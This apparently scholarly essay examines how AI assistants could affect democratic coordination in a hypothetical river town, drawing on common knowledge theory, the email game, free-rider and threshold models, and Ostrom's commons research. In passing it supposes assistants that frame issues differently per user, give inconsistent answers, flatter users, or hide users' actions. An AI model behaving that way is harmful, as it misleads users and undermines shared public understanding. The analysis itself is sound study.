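In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether discussion helps people place the options along a common line. They used data from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced briefing material, discuss an issue in small moderated groups, question experts, and answer the same survey before and after. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit on a single line,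 and this share tended to be larger after deliberation. It grew most on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have gained the most from the discussions. Participants didn't generally agree more about which option was best, so the change wasn't just a result of people coming to want the same thing.

An assistant that described the river as a health problem to Ana and a tax problem to Cara could have the opposite effect, even if everything it told them was true. No experiment has shown that this happens, and political scientists have found fairly few clear cycles in real elections. The more likely harm is a muddled debate in which Cara keeps answering an argument about health with one about money. Participants in a Deliberative Poll get the same briefing and hours of moderated discussion, so the results may not apply to people who only read the same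 newspaper.

### Publics that last

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on temporary assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, such as Deliberative Polls, whose discussions AI might help run. They think democracy depends more on lasting groups, such as parties, movements and associations, whose members have interests to defend and expect to deal with each other again. People who lose a vote accept the result partly because they might win the next one.

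They take their idea of a public from the philosopher John Dewey. The people affected by a problem are a potential public, and they become an actual public when they recognise the problem and act on it together. By this definition, the river town has a potential public of 1,000 people but no actual public.

The main example is ISAIAH, an organising group in Minnesota that includes Islamic centres, churches, child-care centres, students and white working-class people in rural areas. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the group's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition, some of its rural members and its Black barbershops supported the decision. The coalition could easily have split, but its leaders talked the matter through and stayed together. The next year they helped to pass a large package of social legislation through a state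 Senate with a one-vote majority. ISAIAH's former director gives much of the credit to years of regular meetings, including a four-hour session for organisers every other Monday.

On this account, people work out a shared agenda with each other and don't just absorb it from the news. If so, assistants would do the most damage by giving people fewer reasons to go to the meetings. Farrell and Han don't discuss that possibility, but they make a related point about political campaigns that use AI to send each group of voters its own appeal. They argue that such a campaign may win an election but probably leaves its supporters with little sense of common purpose when something divides them. They also think AI might strengthen some groups by helping members find common ground.

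ISAIAH is a success, but Farrell and Han acknowledge that most such groups in America don't work nearly as well. They also note that associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis gain power. A lasting public can pursue its shared agenda at everyone else's expense.

### The people a common agenda left out

A shared agenda also has drawbacks for the people who share it. During the argument over abortion, some suburban white women in ISAIAH felt that the coalition was keeping them from acting on their own interests. Anyone whose main concern is left off the agenda is in a similar position, and when there were only a few newspapers and broadcasters, such people had little say in what the agenda included.

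Nine news sources gave Chapel Hill nearly all its political information in 1968, and they largely agreed on which stories were important. McCombs and Shaw noted that a newspaper used only about 15% of the material available to it on a given day. Much of the coverage was about the campaign itself, and 35% of the major items on George Wallace, the third-party candidate, analysed matters such as his chances of winning. Editors deciding what was important could therefore leave out much that mattered to readers. In the example with 100 issues, a public that follows the same five gets no response on the other 95.

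Giving people more choice could correct some of this. *The effect of selective exposure on agenda diversity* concludes that choice returns some of the power to set the agenda from elites to ordinary citizens. A parent whose child has a rare illness no longer has to wait for an editor to take an interest, because an assistant can explain the research right away. But the same study warns that politicians who can't tell what the public wants may listen more to interest groups, which would move the power to a different elite.

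A neglected group also needs other people's attention. If 3% of the public share a problem and officials ignore anything below 20%, the group has to persuade many people who don't have the problem to care about it. When the public shares an agenda, the group can try to get a story into the news. King and colleagues found that about three small outlets writing on one subject could noticeably raise national discussion of the whole policy area, so the group might not need a famous newspaper. If everyone follows a separate briefing, the group may have to persuade people one at a time.

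Meirick and Edy (2019), in *Consensus without focus*, suggest that news coverage may also widen the public's agenda by creating shared concern about problems outside people's own experience. This weakens the objection, because it means a common source of news doesn't always shorten the list.

How much neglected groups would gain from losing a common agenda therefore depends on how far attention spreads. Going from five shared issues to 24 would help many of them, but with 100, each group could follow its own problem without being able to get anyone else to pay for solving it. In the river town, 30 people with the same unusual lung complaint might learn more about it from their assistants than the local newspaper ever printed, but they would still have to explain to the other 970 why the town should spend money on it.

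## Common knowledge

Even if all 1,000 residents of the river town rank the river first, the public meeting may still be empty, because each might believe the neighbours care about something else. Whether they solve this coordination problem depends partly on what each thinks the others know.

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the teacher will be late. Each might think that nobody else knows. Once a student mentions it aloud, they all know that everyone else knows too.

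Let $K_i(E)$ mean that person *i* knows *E*. In a group of *n* people, the levels of mutual knowledge *M* and common knowledge *C* are then

$$M^1(E) = K_1(E) \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } K_n(E), \qquad M^{m+1}(E) = M^1(M^m(E))$$

$$C(E) = M^1(E) \text{ and } M^2(E) \text{ and } M^3(E) \text{ and } \dots$$

$M^2$ means that everyone knows that everyone knows *E*, and each higher number adds another layer.

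The extra layers of knowledge can change what people do even when everyone already knows the fact itself. In an example from the encyclopedia, diners at a picnic can see each other's faces but not their own, and two of them have barbecue sauce on their faces. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until anyone messy has wiped their face. Everyone could already see at least one messy face. But before the announcement, each messy diner knew their own face might be clean, in which case the other messy diner would see no sauce anywhere. After the announcement, a single messy diner would see only clean faces and wipe their own at the first ring. When nobody does, the two messy diners each realise that there must be two of them, and both wipe their faces at the second ring.

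Nobody can think through an endless list of layers, but the philosopher David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that common knowledge doesn't require it. Suppose a loudspeaker in the town square announces that the river is polluted. Everyone there has reason to believe that the announcement happened, that everyone else there has reason to believe it happened, and that the river is polluted. If they also know that they all draw conclusions in the same way, every further layer follows, whether or not anyone works it out. Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", because what a group takes for granted in this way may be false.

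The economist Robert Aumann gave a different definition in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), based on which situations each person can't tell apart. Suppose a scientist finds that the river is polluted and phones two residents, Maya and Omar, separately. She would have phoned nobody if the river had been clean. Both residents now know about the pollution, but Maya can't rule out that she alone got a call, and if that were so, Omar couldn't rule out that the river was clean. This chain of possibilities leads from the real situation to one with a clean river, and by Aumann's definition, the pollution isn't common knowledge as long as such a chain exists. If the scientist had told them in the same room, there would be no such chain.

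### Why public events matter

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe used common knowledge to explain ceremonies, rallies and expensive advertisements. People at a public event learn what the speaker says and see that everyone else is learning it too. Chwe suggested that this is one reason people in many societies meet in inward-facing circles, where each person can see that the others are paying attention.

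Chwe's best-known example is Apple's advertisement for the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. The computer was incompatible with its rivals, so it was a better purchase if many others bought one too. Viewers knew that millions of others were watching the same advertisement. Apple could have reached as many people with smaller advertisements on obscure programmes, but each viewer would have had little idea how many others had seen them. Chwe also reported that sellers of products like this tended to advertise on popular programmes and paid more per viewer to do so. That fits his explanation, though popular programmes might be worth more for other reasons, such as reaching people who rarely watch television.

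A small group can have common knowledge without any broadcast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Chwe in which four people are each willing to join a revolt if at least three take part. If they are arranged in a square and each knows only whether their two neighbours are willing, everyone knows of three willing people, counting themselves, but nobody revolts. Each worries that the person in the opposite corner may be unwilling, in which case their shared neighbours might know of only two willing people and stay at home. But if three of the four all talk to each other, those three revolt. Close friends may therefore find it easier to start collective action than a larger number of people who hardly know each other.

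### The email game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that many layers of knowledge can be no more useful for coordination than none, even though they may seem nearly as good as common knowledge.

In the encyclopedia's version, Lizzi and Joanna want to eat dinner together at a restaurant with two branches, A and B. Their favourite chef is at A with probability 0.51 and at B with probability 0.49. Each gets 2 if they meet where he is cooking, −4 for going to B alone, and 0 otherwise. Only Lizzi learns where he is. If he is at B, her computer emails Joanna, Joanna's computer automatically confirms, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, assumed here to be 1%.

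If *q* is the chance that the other person goes to B, someone who knows that the chef is there can expect 2*q* − 4(1 − *q*) from going. This is positive only if *q* is more than two-thirds. The encyclopedia's *Rubinstein's Proof* starts with the fewest messages and works upwards:

1. If the chef is at A, Lizzi sends nothing and goes to A.
2. If Joanna receives nothing, either the chef is at A (0.51) or he is at B and the email got lost (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). He is about 99% likely to be at A, so she goes there.
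3. If Lizzi sends an email and gets no confirmation, either her email got lost (0.01) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The chance that Joanna received the email is just under a half. That is less than two-thirds, so Lizzi goes to A even though she knows the chef is at B.
4. If Joanna receives the email but no reply to her confirmation, it is slightly more likely than not that Lizzi never got the confirmation. Lizzi would then go to A, so Joanna does too.

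The same reasoning applies after 17 messages or 17,000. Both women end up at A, where they know the chef isn't.

Lizzi and Joanna would do better without confirmations. If Lizzi sends one email and goes to B, her expected payoff is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94, and Joanna has good reason to join her if she receives the email. Lizzi knows less about what Joanna knows than she would after a long exchange, but she has no missing reply to worry about.

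Rubinstein recognised that real people would probably go to B after a few messages. The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that the calculation gives a different result because it assumes the players' perfect rationality is common knowledge. If one player thinks it likely enough that the other will go to B regardless of the calculation, the two can coordinate after a few messages. The philosopher Richmond Thomason objects that Lederman relies on a vague everyday idea of rationality and should look at how people actually deliberate.

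### How sure people need to be

Lederman has also argued that people never have common knowledge in the strict sense. Suppose Alice and Bob are looking at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. Alice can't rule out that it looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, Bob couldn't rule out that it looked 298 cm tall to Alice, and so on down to 100 cm. They therefore lack common knowledge even that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Daniel Immerman replies that people can often rule out some of the heights in between, so the reasoning stops before it reaches 100 cm.

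If Lederman is right that nobody has common knowledge, assistants can't destroy it. But people can often act together with something weaker. The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) proposed common *p*-belief, in which everyone believes a fact with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone believes it to that degree, and so on. This holds if an event occurs that always makes everyone at least that sure both that it has occurred and that the fact is true.

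For example, suppose that Maya and Omar could take evidence about the river to the council. If both go, each gains 10. If only one goes, that person loses 20, perhaps because the plant is a customer of theirs. Staying at home pays 0. If Maya thinks Omar will go with probability *q*, she can expect

$$10q - 20(1-q) = 30q - 20$$

from going, so it is worthwhile only if *q* is at least two-thirds, the same as in the email game.

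Suppose a radio broadcast asks Maya and Omar to come, and both know such broadcasts reach 90% of residents. If Maya hears it and expects Omar to go if he heard it too, she can expect 30 × 0.9 − 20 = 7 from going. Omar can expect the same, so both go. When both have heard the broadcast, each is 90% sure that both heard it, so this fact is common 0.9-belief.

Now suppose that they hear through private briefings, each of which reaches its recipient with probability 0.6. Maya's expected gain from going is 30 × 0.6 − 20 = −2, so she stays at home, and so does Omar. Neither goes even in the 36% of cases where both get the briefing and know everything they need to know about the river.

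The harm here comes from uncertainty about who else has heard, not from privacy itself. If both knew that the private briefings reached 95% of people, going would be worth 8.5, more than with the broadcast. Briefings that reached everyone would still fail if people believed they reached only 60%. At public events, people can often see who else is there, or at least make a good guess.

A broadcast makes it reasonable for Maya and Omar to expect each other to come, but it doesn't guarantee success either. If each expects the other to ignore it, both will stay at home, and both expectations will turn out to be correct.

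### What people do in experiments

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested whether people respond to these differences in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, participants played a baker who could gain by making hot dog buns, but only if a butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would want to make them only if the price that day was high enough. The groups differed in how news of the price arrived.

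| How the news arrived | Share who made buns |
|---|---|
| A messenger told only the baker | About 10% |
| A messenger told both, but the butcher didn't know that the baker knew | Just under half |
| The butcher also knew that the baker would hear, but not that the baker knew the butcher had heard | Just under half |
| A loudspeaker told everyone | More than in the other groups |

Thomas and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. They concluded that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category and don't simply count layers. The extra layer in the third group seems to have made little difference.

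But the experiment also shows that people often try to coordinate without common knowledge. By the strict logic of the email game, a few layers of knowledge about what others know should be no better than none, yet nearly half of the bakers took the risk. If private assistants leave residents with only mutual knowledge, we would expect fewer of them to act together, but still some.

The bakers also had no reason to leave the work to somebody else. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes mutualistic cooperation, which benefits everyone who takes part, from altruistic cooperation, which leaves the helper worse off. A clean-up involves some of both, and common knowledge mainly helps with the mutualistic part.

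De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, examined how people recognise a public event. In their first study, 60 people read stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one story, the two were gardening together when a car crashed in front of them. On average, participants were 87.7% confident that Edward was thinking there had been a crash, and still 72.5% confident that he held a six-layer belief, along the lines of Sally knowing that he knew that she knew.

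The researchers then showed participants a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could follow, and asked whether it was justified. In a second study, which showed cartoons to 57 people, 89.5% said the sentence was justified when both characters had openly witnessed an event together. Only 17.5% said so when each character had seen the event without knowing about the other. People therefore seem to judge by whether something is out in the open, much as Lewis proposed.

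Even when the characters had only private information, participants were 30–36% confident in layered beliefs that the characters had no grounds for. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the second study, and the third noticed it. The samples were small and the characters were fictional, but users of assistants could easily make the same mistake and assume that everyone else has heard what they have.

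### The same answer in a thousand private conversations

An assistant could give all 1,000 residents the same true answer about the river without creating common knowledge. Everyone would know about the pollution, but a resident who had just read the answer would not know whether the neighbours had asked. This problem remains even if assistants bring people's opinions together, as the convergence argument claims.

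The number of people who ask matters as much as whether the answers match. In the Pew survey that Kotran cites, 42% of American adults had used a chatbot to search for information. Suppose the same share of the town had done so, and all of them had asked about the river. With the payoffs in Maya and Omar's example, someone who knew this could expect 30 × 0.42 − 20 = −7.4 from relying on a random neighbour. Maya may know that Omar uses an assistant every day, which would improve her estimate, but she'd still have to guess whether he had asked about the river.

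### Answers that people can't compare

Not knowing what others have heard also makes it hard to notice when an answer is misleading. Silvia Milano, Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) made this argument about advertising in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*. Anyone walking past a misleading billboard can point it out to a friend or complain about it. Online, each person sees advertisements picked for them and doesn't know what others see. They may miss a job advertisement that went only to men, or not realise that a lender has offered their neighbour better terms.

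Milano and colleagues call this isolation epistemic fragmentation. They argue that teaching consumers to be more careful won't solve it, because even a sophisticated person can't compare an advertisement with one they have never seen. Monitoring by platforms or regulators also has limits, since outsiders often lack the context to tell what would harm a particular person. So they want people to be able to examine and contest advertisements together.

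Assistants could also make it hard for people to notice that they have been told different things. If an assistant tells a parent that the river is safe and tells an angler to avoid it, neither has reason to complain until they talk to each other. Assistants aren't usually trying to sell each user something different, though, and a suspicious user can ask the same question again with memory switched off. The new answer gives some idea of what a stranger would hear, but it doesn't show what any particular person was told. Tools that show people what others were told would help more directly.

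### One word with several meanings

People can also hear the same announcement and understand it differently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) examines what happens when a language model chooses one meaning for a word that has several legitimate ones. People do this too, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ in three ways. Models are cheap to use and always available, so people use them to settle many more questions. Users often treat their answers as final. And unlike a court's ruling, a model's answer normally comes with no procedure for challenging it.

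One risk they list is that a model may explain the same word differently to different users. For example, it might explain equality to one person as having the same legal rights and to another as having the same opportunities. The two could then agree that they want equality, make plans on that basis, and only later discover that they want different things. This undermines Lewis's condition that everyone draws the same conclusion from a public event. If the council announces that the river is "safe", the announcement could be common knowledge without its meaning being so, because Maya's assistant might explain that the water meets the legal limit, while Omar's might tell him that children can swim in it.

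Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe the opposite danger. If an assistant gave everyone one precise meaning for a movement's slogan, the supporters might find out that they had never agreed. A slogan such as "we are the 99%" can unite people with different complaints about debt, housing or wages because it is vague, and diplomats leave some clauses open for the same reason. In the river town, a campaign for a "clean river" might attract both anglers and people who want to close the plant, then fall apart if every assistant defined the phrase as closing the plant.

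It is therefore hard to say in general whether an assistant should explain such words the same way to everyone. A vague slogan may bring many people to the meeting, but they will eventually have to decide what they want from the council. The argument is also conceptual, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't measure how often assistants cause either problem.

### A simulation of common ground

Many separate conversations can also lead a large group to take things for granted, without any announcement. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 500 people in a network of tight clusters joined by a few links. They choose among several mutually exclusive pieces of information, such as rival slang terms. For each item, a person has a number from −1 (certain that others don't know it) to 1 (certain that they do).

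At each step, a random person sends an item to a neighbour, usually one that the sender thinks is widely known. The neighbour is more likely to accept it if they think the same. The sender then updates their number, *x*:

$$x_{\text{new}} = 0.8\,x + 0.2\,z$$

Here *z* is 1 if the sender sees the neighbour accept the item and −1 if the sender sees a rejection. For example, a sender at 0.5 moves to 0.6 after an acceptance and to 0.2 after a rejection. If the sender sees no response, *z* depends on how the sender interprets silence. A sender who considers it neutral uses 0 and moves from 0.5 to 0.4. A neighbour who accepts an item also becomes more certain that it is widely known, and less certain about the others.

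Ye and colleagues simulated two settings. In the one meant to resemble talking face to face, 10% of responses went missing and people took silence as rejection. In the one meant to resemble the internet, half went missing and people took silence as neutral. Across 100 runs of each simulation, the face-to-face population typically ended up with one common ground when there were two, four or eight items, and averaged two when there were 16. The online population ended up with about two groups when there were two items and about 12 when there were 16. Members of the same group agreed about what was widely known, but the groups disagreed with each other.

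The worst results came when simulated people took silence as acceptance. With 8 or 16 items, more than 30% of them could end up sharing common ground with nobody. Each kept repeating things they wrongly thought others had accepted.

A single common ground was most likely when half the responses went missing and people took silence as rejection, because they quickly gave up on most of the items. When feedback was clear, several groups sometimes survived. A population can therefore agree by wrongly dropping things that others would have accepted, which isn't obviously good for a town with an unusual problem.

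The researchers chose these settings to represent kinds of conversation and didn't estimate them from real ones. Everyone in the model responds to others in the same way, no item is truer or more useful than another, and there are no broadcasts or AI assistants. The model therefore gives no prediction about assistants, but it does suggest checking how users interpret an assistant's agreement. An agreeable assistant accepts a person's idea even though no other person has heard it. If users take this as a sign that other people would accept the idea too, they may be in much the same position as the simulated people who misread silence.

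### How a town with assistants could still know

An obvious objection is that people who use assistants still have public channels. They watch football finals, walk past posters and hear sirens. If the river turned orange, they would know without an assistant that their neighbours had noticed. Most voters also don't yet use chatbots for election information.

But how much a public channel helps depends on who people think is paying attention to it. Suppose Maya believes that 90% of residents read the local newspaper's front page. With the payoffs in her example, a story about the river would make going to the council worth 7. Now suppose she thinks a third of those readers have switched to personal summaries from their assistants, which leave the story out. Her estimate falls to 60%, and going is worth −2. If half of those summaries included the story, her estimate would be 75%, and going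 would be worth 2.5. A newspaper could therefore stop helping people act together while most of the town still reads it, but only if enough summaries leave out the important stories. Newspapers that lose readers for any other reason have the same problem.

People can also share their answers. A resident who posts one in a neighbourhood group chat makes it public within the group, since members can see who else belongs. This would work well in a chat that included most of the town. Fifty small chats might not be enough, because *Faulty Communication* shows that the failure in the email game can also occur among larger numbers of players who meet publicly but never all together. Someone also has to think the answer is worth posting, and people who get advice about kitchen filters may not think it would interest anyone else.

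One reply is that an assistant could itself become a public source. If everyone knew that it gave all residents the same daily notice about the town, reading the notice would be a little like hearing the loudspeaker. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) supports this idea. In its version of the email game, a mediator informs both players in the same way, instead of one player informing the other. The players can then coordinate with only mutual knowledge, as long as messages fail rarely enough. Given their payoffs, Maya and Omar could still coordinate at a failure rate of up to one-third if messages fail independently.

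For this to work, residents would need to know that everyone gets the same notice and that most people read it. A company could publish the notice and the number of people who read it, but users would still have to believe that personalisation hadn't changed the notice. Ordinary answers to users' own questions don't meet these conditions, even if the answers happen to be identical.

Some people may act as if they had common knowledge when they don't. Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' studies tended to overestimate how much others knew about each other. A resident who assumes that everyone got the same warning may go to the council when a more careful one would stay at home. If enough residents make that mistake, they will find each other there, but if only a few do, they will find little company and may be less willing to try again.

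### When public agreement sustains a bad norm

Common knowledge can also help keep a harmful arrangement in place. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied preference falsification, in which people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. One of his examples comes from Václav Havel, the Czech dissident and later president. A greengrocer under communism puts a slogan about the workers of the world in his shop window. He doesn't care about it, but he would get into trouble without it. Everyone who walks down the street sees such signs and knows that others see them too, so the shopkeepers' obedience becomes common knowledge without revealing what they think.

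Something similar could happen in the river town. Suppose the plant's owner gives a dinner every year and all 1,000 residents stand to applaud. Privately, 700 of them want an inspection, but each sees 999 others applauding and concludes that a critic would be alone. The dinner is as public as a loudspeaker announcement, so it creates a common belief that the town supports the plant. As Lewis allowed, a common belief can be false. Chwe's account of ceremonies also applies to those that help rulers stay in power, because each person in a cheering crowd can see the others cheering.

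A town without such events might be better off, and private assistants could help people who disagree with a norm. A resident can ask an assistant about the plant's discharge without the neighbours or the owner finding out, and work out an opinion before having to defend it. This privacy matters most where criticism is dangerous, but it depends on the company running the assistant not passing on the conversation.

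But all 700 critics could learn the truth about the river from their assistants and still stand and applaud at the next dinner, since none of them would know about the other 699. Kuran used hidden preferences like these to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including many participants. To change the norm, the critics need to find out how many of them there are. A secret ballot with a published result would show the whole town the number at once without exposing anyone.

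## Free-riding and thresholds in collective action

Suppose the secret ballot goes ahead and the whole town learns that 700 of its 1,000 residents want an inspection of the plant. Somebody still has to pay for it. Each of the 700 would benefit from the inspection even without contributing, so each may prefer to let the others pay. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that this free-rider problem can stop a large group from acting even when all its members want the same thing.

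### Ten people and a shared pot

Ten people each have one token, which they can keep or put in a pot. The organiser triples the pot and shares it equally among all ten, including anyone who gave nothing. If *k* people give, each person's gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{3k}{10} - g$$

where *g* is 1 if that person gave and 0 if they didn't. If all ten give, each gains 2. If one person withholds while nine give, that person gains 2.7 and the others gain 1.7 each. If everyone withholds, each gains 0.

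A token in the pot returns only 0.3 to the person who gave it, so keeping it is better by 0.7 whatever the others do. An assistant that considers only its user's payoff therefore advises keeping the token. If all ten people follow such advice, each gains nothing, though each would have gained 2 if all had contributed. This happens even though every assistant advised its user correctly, and knowing more about each other wouldn't change the advice.

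Whether giving benefits the giver depends on the size of the group. With two people, a token returns 1.5 to its giver, so the giver gains, but with 1,000 it returns only 0.003. Olson thought that large groups usually need either coercion, such as taxes, or selective incentives, which are benefits that only contributors get. A trade union might offer its members cheap insurance, and a river campaign could offer its donors a free test of their tap water. Even an assistant that cared only about its user's payoff might then recommend donating to get the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives pollution as a case where the problem is serious enough that governments pass laws to make people pollute less.

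The advice to withhold also depends on the game being played only once. Suppose the ten play every month and all stop giving as soon as anyone withholds. A person who withholds in the first month gains 2.7 that month and nothing afterwards, while a person who keeps giving gains 4 over the first two months. A selfish user's assistant should then advise giving, provided that the others would notice a missing token and would in fact stop giving.

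### Whose goals the assistant serves

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of AI alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effects on others. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In their example of a direct alignment failure, a developer named Ted tries to build an unbiased program for screening job applicants, but it learns racial bias from its training data. In their example of a social alignment failure, Mark's recommendation system increases engagement as he intended but also makes politics more polarised, and he leaves it running.

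In the token game, an assistant directly aligned with a selfish user advises withholding, while a socially aligned one advises giving. Someone who withholds while the others give gains an extra 0.7, but the other nine lose 0.3 each, or 2.7 in total, so the group is worse off by 2. The 2.7 is an externality, a loss to people who didn't agree to it and aren't compensated.

The two kinds of alignment come closer together if the user cares about other people. Suppose a user values a gain to anyone else at *w* times a gain of their own. Giving a token is then worthwhile if

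$$0.3 + 9 \times 0.3\,w > 1$$

which is true when *w* is more than about 0.26. A user who cares about each of the others roughly a quarter as much as about themselves should give, and a loyal assistant that understood this would say so. For this user, the size of the group hardly matters. With 1,000 people and the same tripled pot, *w* needs to be only about 0.33, because the small benefit goes to many more people.

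Free-riding is therefore an objection to assistants that mistake a user's payoff for the user's goals. A user could steer the assistant away from this mistake by writing "I want to pay my fair share" in the instructions. But many users may never think to do this, and an assistant that learns from behaviour could easily infer, wrongly, that someone who asks for the cheapest option every day doesn't want to pay a fair share.

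An assistant could also go too far in the other direction. Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who misjudges what society wants, or misses a change in what it wants, becomes a dictator. They add that society often has no complete set of preferences for a system to follow, because people may agree on how to rank some options but not others. Nearly everyone in the river town might prefer a clean river to a polluted one, for instance, while disagreeing about whether the company or the council should pay. Social alignment, as they define it, requires a system to respect the points of agreement, but it doesn't settle the remaining disputes.

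The cooperation chapter of Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Edward Hughes and colleagues, applies the free-rider problem to assistants. Some cases are fairly easy because a law settles them. Developers can build in a rule against helping users shoplift, and if a regulator imposes it on all of them, no company can attract customers by breaking it. But no law covers whether someone who can see the neighbourhood fireworks from the street should buy a ticket. The answer depends on local customs and on what other people do, so Hughes and colleagues doubt that developers could write all the necessary rules in advance.

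Hughes and colleagues also argue that assistants might make the problem worse by giving many people a powerful way to pursue their own interests without the social norms and concern for reputation that normally restrain them. They compare this to software that buys up concert tickets for resale. A resident who would be embarrassed to refuse a neighbour at the door may feel nothing when an assistant declines an email on their behalf. But Hughes and colleagues also think networked assistants could help, for example by routing cars to reduce congestion or running household appliances when green electricity is plentiful.

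Many people are more willing to contribute to a shared good when others contribute too. In a 2001 experiment with 44 students in Switzerland, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked participants how much they would put into a shared pot for each amount the others might give. About half gave more when the others gave more, and just under a third gave nothing regardless. Those who responded to others still tended to give a little less than the others did. If everyone gave 90% of the previous round's average, contributions would fall by more than half in seven rounds.

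A user like this might tell an assistant to give a token only if at least six of the other nine users do. If all ten users set that instruction, everyone giving and nobody giving are both stable outcomes. The free-rider problem has become a coordination problem, in which uncertainty about the others can keep people from acting.

### When one person's threshold decides the outcome

This user's threshold is six. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

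Suppose 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts to protest alone. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one protester and joins, which makes two, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins as well. This continues until all 100 are protesting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would be willing to be the second protester, and the first would protest alone. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, and the two crowds would look practically identical in a survey.

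The second crowd could still produce a full protest. If somebody wandered in by accident and became the second protester, the two people with thresholds of 2 would join and the rest would follow. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* explains that the economist Thomas Schelling had also studied situations with more than one stable outcome. Granovetter asked specifically which outcome a crowd reaches if it starts with nobody acting.

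Private advice could move a threshold in either direction. Suppose that speaking at the council costs a resident 10 in time and worry, and that each additional person who comes makes it worth 0.5 more, because the council is more likely to listen. The threshold *T* is the cost *c* divided by the benefit per companion *b*:

$$T = \frac{c}{b} = \frac{10}{0.5} = 20$$

If an assistant drafts the resident's speech and explains the procedure, the cost might fall to 5 and the threshold to 10. If it recommends a good kitchen filter instead, a clean river may be worth only half as much to the resident, which doubles the threshold to 40. An assistant that does both leaves the threshold at 20.

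Small changes matter most when they affect everyone in the same way. If a popular assistant became slightly more cautious and raised all 100 thresholds in the first crowd by one, nobody would have a threshold of 0, so the protest would never begin. If it became slightly bolder and lowered the thresholds in the second crowd by one, all 100 would join. The default behaviour of one widely used model might therefore matter more to a protest than any amount of personalisation. With steered assistants, some thresholds would go up and others down, and the outcome would depend heavily on the few people willing to go first.

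The model also suggests that assistants would do less damage to a campaign already under way. Once all 100 people are in the square, each can see 99 others, so raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 makes nobody leave. Hughes and colleagues make the related point that a small change in conditions may tip a society out of cooperation, and that restoring it may take a much larger change in the other direction.

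Thresholds describe free riders less well. A free rider may join when 20 others have come but go home when 300 have, because their help no longer seems necessary.

### How groups look after what they share

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that free-riding doesn't always ruin a shared resource. For *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared cases that had lasted for generations, including Swiss alpine pastures and Spanish irrigation systems, with others that had failed. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule barred people from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule limited grazing and was easy to check.

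Ostrom identified eight conditions that the successful cases tended to share. Most of them require people to talk to each other or check on each other, though Ostrom didn't sort them this way.

| Condition | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Monitoring |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Communication |
| Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | Communication |
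| Monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users | Monitoring |
| Penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences | Monitoring |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | Communication |
| Outside authorities let the users organise | Neither directly |
| Several layers of organisation for large resources | Both |

In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of such arrangements and found that the evidence supported the conditions fairly well. In laboratory experiments, Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner also found that people managed a shared resource much better when they could talk, even if nobody could enforce their promises.

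Assistants could make monitoring easier. A resident's assistant might read a water sensor every hour, or notice that the plant's monthly report is late. But communication between neighbours could get worse if people take their complaints to an assistant before, or instead of, talking to each other. The experiments on sycophancy found that agreeable chatbots made people less willing to repair a conflict. An assistant that hides its user's actions from others would also make it harder for them to apply small penalties to people who break the rules.

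The river case only partly resembles Ostrom's cases. Her herders and farmers mostly used a resource in similar ways and depended on each other to preserve it. The plant benefits from discharging waste into the river and may not need the residents' cooperation. Good rules could help 1,000 residents fund a campaign, but the company would still have to agree to the result.

### Language models in commons games

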